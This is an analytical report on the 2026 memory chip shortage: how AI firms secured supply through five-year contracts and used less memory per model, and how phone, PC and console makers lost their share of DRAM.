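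Suppose a data centre used to cost 100, of which 8 was for memory, and only the price of memory changed. For memory to reach 30% of the total, its cost must rise to 39, bringing the total to 131. A company with a fixed budget could then build 24% less. These figures are an upper limit on the effect of price, because servers also contain more memory than they did in 2024.

However, budgets were not fixed. TrendForce expected the big cloud companies to spend over $600 billion in 2026, 40% more than in 2025, EMSNow reported. If data centres became 31% more expensive, spending 40% more would buy only about 7% more of them, while doubling spending would buy 52% more. Later in 2026, Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* forecast that hyperscalers would spend over $1 trillion that year, more than twice what they had planned in January. Deloitte did not expect the extra money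 to increase the memory supply much for a year or two.

AI companies can get more hardware by spending more only if they take memory from other buyers. As long as phone and computer makers still have memory that AI companies can outbid them for, the shortage makes data centres more expensive but doesn't stop AI companies from building more. Once AI companies have outbid most other buyers, spending more only raises the price of memory, and the shortage limits how much they can build. The forecast that the shortage would only raise costs would be wrong if hyperscalers kept increasing their spending but the number of accelerators they received stopped growing.

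### A larger share for the largest firms

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, expressed the least concern. It said that even with a limited supply of chips, large firms could keep scaling up their models until 2030 by taking a larger share of those chips. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of training runs had similarly assumed that one lab might own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips.

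The computing power available for one firm's largest training run is

world's chips × the firm's share × the part of its chips used for the run × the length of the run.

A firm's computing power depends on the world's stock of chips and the firm's share of that stock. A memory shortage affects only the world's stock. If that stock doubled while a firm's share rose from 10% to 40%, the firm would have eight times as much computing power.

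The leading labs were growing in this way. Patel said OpenAI went from 0.6 gigawatts to 2 during 2025, and he expected it to pass 6 by the end of 2026. He thought it would have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs installed in 2026. A lab can also increase its share without new chips by offering the owner of a set of H100s more money when another company's lease runs out. Some were doing this at $2.40 an hour.

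A share cannot exceed 100%, though, so this source of growth runs out. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Suppose that a firm starts with 25% of the world's chips and that the other factors stay constant. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* each year, the share it needs after *n* years is

25% × (4 ÷ *g*)ⁿ.

| Yearly growth of the world's chips | Years until the firm needs 40% | Years until it needs 100% |
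|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 2-fold | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| None | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Under these assumptions, the firm can sustain the trend until 2030 by taking a larger share of the world's chips only if those chips still increase almost threefold a year and the firm ends up with nearly all of them. If its share is limited to 40%, even 3.4-fold growth is not quite enough. The firm can also move chips from serving customers to training, or train for longer. If its largest run uses only a tenth of its chips, it could in principle make the run several times bigger without buying more, but it would lose revenue that pays for the chips.

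Several firms also want a larger share of the chip supply, and they cannot all get one. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more capacity after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, but TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Nvidia had placed its orders much earlier. Google had also agreed to sell about a million of its own TPUs to Anthropic, by Patel's account before Google's executives realized how scarce the chips would become.

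## How AI firms secured memory and learned to use less of it

New factories could add little memory before 2028. Until then, an AI company could get more done only by reserving supply ahead of other buyers or by using each gigabyte more efficiently, and the largest companies did both.

### Five-year contracts

Memory makers had signed "long-term agreements" for years, but in August 2026 Micron's Mehrotra called the name a misnomer. The old agreements lasted 12 months and did not require customers to buy, according to *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026). The new ones usually last five years and require customers to put down money.

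The three big makers chose different terms, which 박 (2026) compared that same month in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. The table adds what SK Hynix said in October, reported by 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, and Micron's June figures, from its *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

| Maker | Usual length | Output covered | Price terms | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
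| Samsung | Five years, extended by a year every year | 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity (planned) | Floor for standard products | Prepayments, about a quarter received by August |
| SK Hynix | Five years | Over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Agreed range that follows the market | Deposits |
| Micron | To the end of 2030, three years for carmakers | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND | Mostly a floor and a ceiling | $22 billion in deposits and other commitments |

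Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that, by the end of July, Samsung had signed memory deals with its five largest data-centre customers and was in final talks with five more. People in the industry took the first five to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Samsung's total advance payments from customers rose 70.4% in the first half of the year, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*.

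SK Hynix said in October that it had 14 such agreements and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. That included memory that customers were still negotiating for, and the signed agreements covered only a little more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. Still, customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix could supply, and some wanted contracts longer than five years.

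In May, The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some customers had offered to fund dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and to finance its purchases of EUV machines. One proposal concerned the first phase of the company's new factory complex in Yongin. SK Hynix hesitated because it had plenty of cash, and a customer that paid for a production line could expect lower prices and priority access to the output. One source also said that chip suppliers did not want to favour one AI company and then see it lose to a rival.

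The money would not have bought much memory quickly anyway. One source described SK Hynix's spare capacity as "essentially zero", and according to Patel, clean rooms were the bottleneck until about 2028. Even if a customer had paid for an EUV machine in 2026, SK Hynix might have had no clean-room space for it.

### Who bears the risk

Micron disclosed the most about its contracts. They are "take-or-pay" agreements, under which the customer must pay for a fixed volume even if it no longer needs the memory. Mehrotra said they contain no exit clause. In the largest contracts, the price of existing products follows the market between a floor and a ceiling. Micron set the ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026.

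It did not publish the floor, but said that its gross margin at that price would be well above its best quarter in any earlier boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*, put that record in the low 60s of percent. Micron's margin in the spring of 2026 was about 85%, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. If the cost stays the same, the price that leaves a margin of 62% is

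$15 ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ $39.

The floor is therefore probably at least 40% of the ceiling. Micron's totals give a similar range. At spring prices and flat volumes, a fifth of its DRAM and a third of its NAND would bring in about $38 billion a year, or $172 billion by the end of 2030. The contracts guarantee about $100 billion, which is 58% of that total. If volumes grow by 20% a year, the guaranteed share falls to 38%.

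Suppose that the ceiling is $100 and the floor $40:

| Market price | Customer pays | Who gains from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $100 | Customer, by $50 |
| $70 | $70 | Neither |
| $20 | $40 | Micron, by $20 |

The customer gets a guaranteed supply and protection from further price rises. In return, it takes on much of the risk of a crash, including the risk that it will need less memory. If TrendForce's forecasts for the second half of 2026 were right, the market price of DRAM at the end of the year was 24 to 36% above the price ceiling, so these customers were paying about a fifth to a quarter less than the market price.

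Lichtenberg reported that Micron agreed to price ceilings partly because its biggest customers had objected to its prices. The ceilings do not cover new products, for which Micron can negotiate a premium, so they give less protection to a customer that moves to a new generation of HBM each year than to one that keeps buying DDR5.

About $18 billion of the $22 billion in security is cash. S&P Global (2026) noted that the deposits are unrestricted, so Micron can spend them. Micron will return most of the money in the second half of the contracts, so the deposits are a kind of loan from its customers. A customer that abandons its contract loses its deposit. But $22 billion is only about a fifth of the guaranteed revenue, and in a deep slump a customer might rather lose its deposit than pay double the market price for years. Micron would then have to enforce the contract in court or renegotiate.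 The Korea Times' sources said other makers had discussed asking for 30 to 40% of the cash upfront.

The guarantee is also small next to Micron's sales. The guaranteed $100 billion comes to about $22 billion a year over four and a half years, while Micron expected revenue of $50 billion in the summer quarter of 2026 alone. The contracts would not prevent a crash, but they would keep Micron profitable on part of its output during one.

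Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* estimated that long-term agreements lasted three years on average, less than the five that the makers emphasized.

### What memory cost the hyperscalers

Deloitte, using figures from SemiAnalysis, gave memory's share of hyperscalers' data-centre spending as about 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. Lichtenberg reported that Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, put memory at about 35% of spending on AI infrastructure and called it a "memory tax".

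Deloitte's own analysis gives a lower figure for AI servers. It found that memory made up about a quarter of the parts cost of some high-end AI racks, and it cited an estimate that servers account for about 60% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Memory would then be about 15% of the data centre's cost. Both this figure and the higher one can be right if hyperscalers also spent heavily on solid-state drives and on memory for general-purpose servers, as the boom in server memory suggests they did.

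In late April Microsoft said it expected capital spending of $190 billion for the year, including $25 billion from higher prices for chips and other components. Those higher prices added about 15% to the $165 billion it would otherwise have spent. Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and gave component prices as the main reason. It also told investors it was "striking deals throughout the supply chain" to secure parts for later years.

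Microsoft's 15% is about half the earlier example's 31% upper limit on the effect of memory prices. A lower figure makes sense because capital spending also covers land, buildings and power equipment, and some of the memory came under older contracts. Neither company cut its plans because of the prices.

### Why AI companies could pay

AI companies can afford memory prices that phone makers cannot because memory costs little compared with the revenue an accelerator generates. A GB200 module has 480 gigabytes of ordinary low-power DRAM, or 240 for each of its two GPUs. Patel said phone memory cost $3 to $4 per gigabyte before the shortage. At $3.50, each GPU's share would cost $840, and at five times that price it would cost $4,200. Spread over five years, the extra $3,360 is about $670 a year.

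Patel put the rent for a gigawatt of AI capacity at roughly $10 billion a year. If each GPU draws 1.9 kilowatts, as in the earlier calculation for the GB200, that is about $19,000 a year per GPU. The fivefold price of DRAM comes to about $670 a year per GPU, or 3.5% of the rent, so an owner who refused to pay it would lose far more in rent than they saved.

For a hypothetical phone that sells for $150 and has 4 gigabytes of DRAM, the same price rise would increase the cost of the memory from $14 to $70. The extra $56 is more than a third of the selling price, and probably more than the maker's profit on the phone. The maker would have to charge more, fit less memory or stop making the phone.

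The comparison depends on the rent that data-centre owners can charge for AI chips. If AI companies had trouble finding customers, rents would fall and the owners would become as careful about memory prices as phone makers are. But in 2026 the rent on old H100s was rising.

### Fewer bytes per number

The simplest way to save memory is to store a model's weights less precisely. Developers used to keep weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. In an 8-bit or 4-bit format, a small group of weights shares a scaling factor, and each weight is rounded to one of a limited set of levels. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels, so careless rounding makes the model worse, but developers can train the model with the rounding in place so that the weights adjust to the errors.

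For a model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.6, the sizes are

16 bits: 2,000 GB  
8 bits: 1,000 GB  
4 bits: 500 GB.

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 saves 1,500 gigabytes of HBM per copy of the model. That much memory would cost $48,000 at $4 per gigabit, the price HBM4 was heading towards in late 2025. A GB200 rack can also read all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds instead of 3.5. Epoch AI assumed 4 bits in its calculations for Kimi K2.6, so its estimates of computing capacity already include this saving. The number of bits can be halved only twice more before each weight is a single bit.

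### A smaller KV cache

Shrinking the KV cache saves more memory. A language model has many layers, each with many "attention heads" that draw on earlier parts of the text. In the original design, every head stores two lists of numbers in this cache, a key and a value, for each token so far. Many later models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value per token.

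The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a more thorough method, multi-head latent attention, in 2024. For each token, a layer stores one short list of numbers (the "latent"), from which the model computes the keys and values of all its heads when it needs them. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile when the processor would otherwise be idle until data arrived. DeepSeek reported that the first model to use the method had a cache 93% smaller than its predecessor's.

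DeepSeek's V3 model has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and every key or value is a list of 128 numbers. Without any sharing, a layer would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

With eight groups of heads it would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048, and with latent attention it stores 576. For one user with a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the whole cache would be:

| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Bytes per number | Cache for one user |
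|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 32,768 | 2 | 512 GB |
| Eight groups | 2,048 | 2 | 32 GB |
| Latent attention | 576 | 2 | 9.0 GB |
| Latent attention, 8-bit | 576 | 1 | 4.5 GB |

Hardly anyone would serve a large model without sharing, so the fair comparison is with the eight groups. Compared with them, latent attention with 8-bit numbers saves 27.5 gigabytes per user, or about $880 of HBM at $4 per gigabit. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method, which is why Epoch AI's figure for its cache at this length was only a little over 4 gigabytes.

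The smaller cache also makes the model faster. Suppose a GB200 rack serves 100 such users at once with a 500-gigabyte model. With 32 gigabytes of cache per user, the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights and 5.6 to read the caches, for a total of 6.4 milliseconds per token. With 4.5 gigabytes per user, the total is about 1.7 milliseconds. The rack can then produce almost four times as many tokens with the same HBM, if the HBM runs at its full rated speed and arithmetic does not become the bottleneck.

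### Moving the cache out of HBM

A conversation's cache has to be in HBM only while the model is writing. When a user stops to read an answer, or an AI agent waits for another program, the operator can copy the cache to cheaper memory and fetch it back later. Without this copy, the operator would have to keep the cache in HBM or delete it and process the whole conversation again.

Figures from Ma and Patterson show how long it takes to read a 4.5-gigabyte cache from each kind of memory:

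| Memory | Read speed | Time to read 4.5 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 1,638 GB/s | 2.7 milliseconds |
| One DDR5 module | 51 GB/s | 88 milliseconds |
| One flash card | 4 GB/s | 1.1 seconds |

A delay of 88 milliseconds, or even a second, is acceptable once, when the user returns to a conversation. It would be far too slow if it occurred for every token, because at 35 tokens a second the user receives one every 29 milliseconds. Moving the cache therefore saves HBM only while a conversation is idle.

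It also shifts demand to DRAM and flash, which were scarce too. Micron told investors that AI data centres were adding racks of storage for context, and SK Hynix described the growth of the KV cache as a new opportunity for NAND.

### Separate machines for reading and writing

A GPU that both reads prompts and writes answers underuses its expensive HBM while reading and its arithmetic units while writing. Ma and Patterson note that operators often run the two phases on different servers. The servers that write answers can then handle larger batches, so they generate more tokens each time they load the model's weights from memory.

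After reading the prompt, one server has to send the cache to the other. Over a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, a 4.5-gigabyte cache takes 90 milliseconds to send and a 32-gigabyte cache takes 640 milliseconds. By shrinking the cache, latent attention also makes this arrangement more practical.

Splitting the work saves HBM directly if the servers that read prompts don't use any. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a chip for such servers, the Rubin CPX. It has 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, which does not need stacking or advanced packaging. But GDDR7 is still DRAM, so making it uses wafers that could have made other DRAM.

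### Less memory in each machine

By the autumn of 2026, accelerator designers were also accepting less HBM per chip. SK Hynix confirmed in October that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of 8. It explained that HBM was limiting how many accelerators these customers could build, so they wanted more stacks from the same number of dies. One of these customers was reportedly Nvidia, which was also said to have lowered the speed it required of HBM4, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026).

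With 1,200 dies, a maker can build 100 stacks of 12 or 150 stacks of 8. If each die holds 3 gigabytes, switching to 8-die stacks cuts the memory of an accelerator with eight stacks from 288 gigabytes to 192, but the same number of dies provides enough HBM for 50% more accelerators. SK Hynix expected some customers to move to a newer generation, HBM4E, at the same time. If HBM4E dies hold 4 gigabytes each, the accelerator would have 256 gigabytes, 11% less than with the original 12-die stacks.

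Shorter stacks reduce capacity but not bandwidth, because the connection between the stack and the processor stays the same. Designers were giving up capacity, the part of HBM they could best replace with smaller caches and cheaper memory. Their use of shorter stacks is also some of the clearest evidence that HBM was limiting the number of accelerators in 2026. If packaging or processor dies had been the only bottleneck, designers would have had no reason to accept less capacity to get more stacks.

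Buyers of ordinary servers also economized on memory. In June Micron raised its forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from a little over 10% to nearly 20%. It attributed the faster growth partly to customers adding less DRAM per server than it had expected, which let them build more servers from their allocations.

### SRAM instead of HBM

A few companies tried to do without HBM. The American start-up Groq built its chips around on-die SRAM. On 24 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and was hiring its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a deal that CNBC valued at $20 billion.

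SRAM's drawback is its limited capacity. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a 500-gigabyte model would need about 2,200 chips, not counting the memory for users' caches. Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole wafer, fits 44 gigabytes of SRAM on each, so the same model would need 12. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on both companies' chips, and both had to add external DRAM.

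In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 256 Groq chips, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, to supplement racks of its Rubin GPUs. Four of these racks could hold the 500-gigabyte model. The combination gives customers faster answers, but it replaces only part of the memory because the GPUs still need their HBM. SRAM also takes up space on logic wafers, which were becoming scarce too.

### Ordinary DRAM

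Low-power DRAM offers more capacity than HBM for less money. Qualcomm's AI200 accelerator, announced in October 2025, has 768 gigabytes of low-power DRAM on each card, far more than the HBM on any GPU. Even before the shortage, HBM was getting more expensive while conventional DRAM was getting cheaper. Ma and Patterson found that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of a gigabyte of DDR4 fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

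Ordinary DRAM is slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By Ma and Patterson's figures, a designer needs 32 DDR5 modules to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack. Those modules would hold 2,048 gigabytes, compared with 48 for the stack, and draw 384 watts, compared with 40. Low-power modules would draw 96 watts, but the designer would still have to connect 32 of them to match each stack.

Patel objected that ordinary DRAM would leave the processor waiting for data and would offer capacity that operators could not use, since each extra user adds a cache that the processor must read for every token. Reading a full HBM4 stack takes 29 milliseconds, while reading a full DDR5 module takes 1.25 seconds, so a model that read the whole module for each token would write less than one word a second.

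Patel said that Anthropic could probably have cut the price of Opus 4.6 to a quarter or a fifth by running it at half the speed, and he took the fact that it had not as evidence that customers do not want slower service. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a batch service at half price for work that can wait up to 24 hours, so some customers do accept delays for a discount, which weakens his evidence. The objection about bandwidth still holds, and it explains why low-power DRAM has so far suited small models and prompt processing better than large models that generate text for many users.

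### High-bandwidth flash

The flash maker SanDisk proposed stacking NAND dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies, and SK Hynix later joined the project. Ma and Patterson expect one stack of this high-bandwidth flash to hold 512 gigabytes and deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second. It would match the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack and have ten times the capacity. A single stack could store the entire Kimi K2.6 model.

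Flash wears out when a computer writes to it too often, so it cannot hold a KV cache that changes with every token. It suits weights, which do not change while the model runs, and data that changes slowly, such as a library of documents that many users search. Each read also takes microseconds to start, compared with 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM, and fetches at least 4 kilobytes. A system with high-bandwidth flash would therefore still need some HBM.

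Speed also limits the technology. Reading all 512 gigabytes of a stack takes 0.31 seconds, so an operator would have to spread a model over many stacks or use them for weights that the model seldom needs. Many large models have such weights because they consist of hundreds of "experts" and use only a few of them for any one token. Ma and Patterson presented the technology as a research opportunity, with open questions about software and how much HBM to keep, and it did not add to the supply of memory in 2026.

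### Rationing AI services

When memory savings and supply contracts were not enough, AI companies limited what customers could use. In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers reach their five-hour limits sooner during busy weekday hours, saying it was managing growing demand. Earlier that month, it had doubled the allowance at other times.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new customers for its individual paid Copilot plans in April and tightened the limits for existing ones. It blamed long coding sessions by AI agents, which used far more computing power than the plans had allowed for. OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, its video app. The company mentioned growing demand for computing power, but also a wish to concentrate on fewer products.

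All three companies cited computing power, and none named memory. Memory could still have been a cause, because these companies buy or rent complete machines. They would experience an HBM shortage as a late delivery or a higher rent, and might not know which part was missing. There were also other causes. Patel said in March that several cloud companies were behind on promised capacity because their data centres were late. He expected Anthropic, which had signed too few contracts in advance, to turn to suppliers it would once have avoided.

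In May Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers and stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for individual subscribers. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic could relax its limits without needing newly made memory chips.

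## Phones and personal computers lose their share of supply

Gartner and Micron forecast that DRAM output would grow by only 12 to 20% in 2026. Data centre operators wanted far more than that increase, so the rest had to come from supply that other buyers would have used. Prices rose until some of those buyers, chiefly makers of cheap phones and laptops, bought less memory or stopped making certain models.

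### The cost of memory in a phone

Patel worked through the cost for an iPhone, which he believed had 12 gigabytes of DRAM. The price per gigabyte had tripled by March 2026:

12 GB × $4 = $48  
12 GB × $12 = $144

He rounded these to $50 and $150. Flash storage had also become more expensive, so he estimated the total increase in Apple's costs at about $150 per phone and expected customers to pay $250 more. The $250 figure would be right if Apple kept a 40% gross margin on the extra cost ($150 ÷ 0.6 = $250). If Apple passed on only the extra cost, customers would pay $150 more.

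A cheap phone has less memory, but its price is lower still. This comparison uses a typical expensive phone and the hypothetical $150 phone from the earlier example:

| | Expensive phone | Cheap phone |
|---|---|---|
| Original selling price | $1,000 | $150 |
| DRAM | 12 GB | 4 GB |
| DRAM cost at $4 per GB | $48 | $16 |
| DRAM cost at $12 per GB | $144 | $48 |
| Increase as a share of selling price | 10% | 21% |

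By the second quarter of 2026, memory made up over 65% of the parts cost of low-end phones, according to *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) from the market research firm IDC. Memory costs had risen by nearly 300% in a year, or almost fourfold. In a phone with $100 of parts, the $65 of memory would have cost about $16 a year earlier. If the other parts cost the same as before, the total would have been about $51, so the parts cost of a cheap phone would have nearly doubled. Makers of these phones already had very thin margins.

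Phone makers can also install less memory. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) predicted that a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage might be replaced by one with 8 gigabytes of DRAM and 128 of storage at the same price. But at $12 per gigabyte, 8 gigabytes of DRAM cost $96, twice what 12 gigabytes used to cost.

More than 360 million phones sold for under $150 in 2025. Phones in that price range made up nearly 60% of the market in Africa and 30% in India. Most of their makers planned to cut specifications or move to models above $200, which IDC thought few customers in those markets would buy. IDC expected many people to keep their old phones or buy used ones, and some to go back to basic phones without apps.

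### IDC's forecasts

IDC revised its forecast for 2026 phone shipments four times in a year:

| Date of forecast | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | −0.9% | – |
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% |
| 2 December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

The earliest forecast, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025), hardly allowed for the memory shortage. It projected that total shipments would fall by about 11 million, with Apple accounting for about 10 million of that because it was moving the launch of its basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027. IDC did warn of lower sales of cheaper Android phones, and that same month it published two more pessimistic scenarios, the worse of which had a high single-digit percentage decline. The next forecast, *Worldwide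 Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), published in February, was worse than either scenario.

In May, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) attributed the decline to the war between the United States and Iran as well as to the memory shortage. The war had raised oil prices and transport costs. IDC expected poorer regions to lose the most, with shipments falling 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in early 2026 cost over $800.

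The August forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) was too pessimistic about 2026. It assumed that shipments would fall 27.2% in the second half of the year. They fell 22.0% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). That was still the steepest quarterly fall on record.

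In December IDC raised its 2026 forecast to 1.09 billion phones (TechSpot, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*, 2026) and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million, to 953 million (Gangwar, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, 2026). (The August figure for 2027 in the table is calculated from that cut.) Some of the change comes from phones being made earlier. IDC noted in October that several phone makers had raised production despite weak sales because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. But the 2026 forecast rose by only about 34 million phones, so early production explains at most half of the cut for 2027.

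Counterpoint forecast almost the same fall for 2026, 13.9%, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). But it expected a further fall of 6% in 2027, half of IDC's figure.

Forecasts for personal computers fell in a similar way. In November 2025 IDC expected shipments to fall by 2.4% in 2026. *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%* (Ubrani and Reith, 2026) put the fall at 11.3% in March, and by December IDC expected a fall of 13.9%, to 255 million. In February IDC had expected shipments to be flat in 2027, but in December it forecast 227 million, the fewest since 2005.

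Computer makers had rushed to ship machines before memory got more expensive, which kept shipments up early in 2026 and made the later fall look worse. Third-quarter shipments dropped 20.1%, from 78.5 million to 62.7 million (Silva, 2026, *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*). IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributed the drop partly to stock that makers and shops had built up earlier. The full-year decline is therefore a better measure of lost sales.

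### Patel's 800 million phones

In March 2026 Patel projected much lower phone sales than IDC did. He thought they might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

The first of these numbers had proved too low by the end of September. *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026) reports that phone makers shipped 289.7 million phones in the first quarter. They shipped another 276.3 million in the second quarter and 255.3 million in the third, for a nine-month total of 821 million. Patel had started from a base of about 1.1 billion phones a year, while IDC counted 1.27 billion in 2025. He also projected a steeper fall, 27% from his own base compared with IDC's 14%. Sales would have to fall another 45% in a single year to reach 600 million in 2027.

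Patel relied on reports that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range phones. In the second quarter, Xiaomi's total shipments fell 26% and Oppo's fell 17%, but IDC found that Samsung's rose 8% and Apple's rose 15%. Apple and Samsung had secured memory early, and memory made up a smaller share of their phones' cost.

He was right about which phones would disappear. In December, IDC forecast that shipments of phones under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Subtracting the sub-$200 phones from total shipments leaves 734 million more expensive phones in 2025 and 773 million in 2027, so the whole forecast decline is in the cheap tier.

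Part of that is only a change in price. Gangwar reported that IDC expected the average phone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027, to $682. At the same rate, a $150 phone would rise to $225 and no longer count as cheap. The average also rises because cheap models drop out of it, so the price of an individual model would probably rise less.

### How much memory the lost sales released

The amount of memory released depends on how much each missing device would have contained, which has to be a guess. Suppose that the average phone has 8 gigabytes of DRAM, the average lost phone 4, and the average computer 16. Phones and computers then used about 15 billion gigabytes in 2025, a third of the roughly 45 billion that the industry made. (Patel's higher figure for consumer devices, more than half, may include tablets, televisions and consoles.)

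Compared with 2025, IDC's latest figures for 2026 show 177 million fewer phones and 41 million fewer computers:

177 million × 4 GB ≈ 0.7 billion GB  
41 million × 16 GB ≈ 0.7 billion GB

The total of 1.4 billion gigabytes is about 3% of the world's DRAM. Phone sales fell by 14%, but the memory used in phones fell by only 7% because the lost sales were of phones with half the average memory. Patel had also said that halving phone sales would not halve the memory phones use.

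Putting less memory in each device might free more memory than lost sales would. Removing one gigabyte from each of the 1.09 billion phones still sold would free about 1.1 billion gigabytes. But customers were also moving to expensive models with more memory, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Lost sales account for about 9% of the memory that phones and computers together used in 2025, close to the 7% reduction that Gartner forecast.

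An AI accelerator uses a great deal of memory by comparison. For one GPU in Nvidia's GB300, counting the HBM at the three-to-one trade ratio and adding 240 gigabytes for the processor, as in the GB200, the equivalent in ordinary DRAM is

288 × 3 + 240 = 1,104 GB,

as much as in 276 phones with 4 gigabytes each. The 1.4 billion gigabytes would supply about 1.25 million such GPUs. At 1.9 kilowatts each, they draw 2.4 gigawatts, when Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026.

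Most of the additional memory for AI therefore came from growth in output. If the industry made 12% more DRAM than in 2025, the increase was 5.4 billion gigabytes, almost four times the amount freed by lower phone and computer sales. Phone and computer makers bought less than before, and their share of all DRAM fell from 33% to about 27%. In an ordinary year they would have kept their share and received 3.2 billion gigabytes more, enough for 5.5 gigawatts of AI hardware. This is a better measure of what they gave up than the drop in their purchases, although some of that memory went to general-purpose servers.

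### How much more the device makers could give up

The cheapest phones were the easiest source of memory, but few of them will be left by 2027. IDC forecasts that shipments will fall that year by another 137 million phones and 28 million computers. Under the same assumptions, this would free 1 billion gigabytes of memory, enough for 1.7 gigawatts. The 180 million phones still selling for under $200 would contain about 0.7 billion gigabytes in total, so even if none of them were made, AI companies would gain only another 1.2 gigawatts.

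The other phones and computers would still hold nearly 12 billion gigabytes of memory, enough in principle for about 20 gigawatts of AI hardware a year. But AI companies would have to outbid buyers who are much less sensitive to price. If the price of DRAM doubled again, from $12 to $24 per gigabyte, the memory in a 12-gigabyte phone would cost $144 more. Many customers would pay that on a $1,000 phone, especially if they buy in instalments. Gangwar reported that IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027. IDC also expected the phone industry's revenue to rise by 1.9%, to $650 billion, which would let the industry keep bidding for memory.

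Long-term contracts also reduced the supply available to other buyers. AI customers had secured about half of available memory capacity by December, according to an IDC estimate reported by TechSpot. In October, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) put the share under all long-term agreements at up to 70%. Moving another 5% of output to AI would take a tenth of what other buyers have left if contracts cover half of output, and a sixth if they cover 70%. At the higher share, phone makers without contracts would face much larger price rises for the same gain to AI.

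Device makers could thus keep giving up memory through 2027, but the amounts were small compared with what AI companies wanted. According to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), IDC expected phone shipments to grow again in 2028, by 3.1% to 982 million. IDC also expected computer shipments to grow by 4.0% that year.

### Graphics cards, consoles and cars

Nvidia's gaming graphics cards compete with its AI chips for memory. One of those chips, the Rubin CPX, was designed to use as much GDDR7 as eight 16-gigabyte gaming cards, and Nvidia can earn more from data centres than from gamers.

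Game consoles have the same problem as cheap phones. If memory rises from $4 to $12 per gigabyte, a hypothetical $500 console with 16 gigabytes costs $128 more to make, about a quarter of its price. The maker cannot install less memory halfway through a console's life, because developers have written games for the original amount. Ubrani and Reith expected tablet shipments to fall by 7.6% in 2026, a smaller drop than for computers. IDC explained that memory is a smaller part of a tablet's cost.

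The extra $128 is less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 car with the same 16 gigabytes of memory. Carmakers can afford it, but they depend on older types of memory that the big memory makers were cutting back, and one missing chip can hold up a finished car. Micron offered them three-year contracts that protect against such delays.

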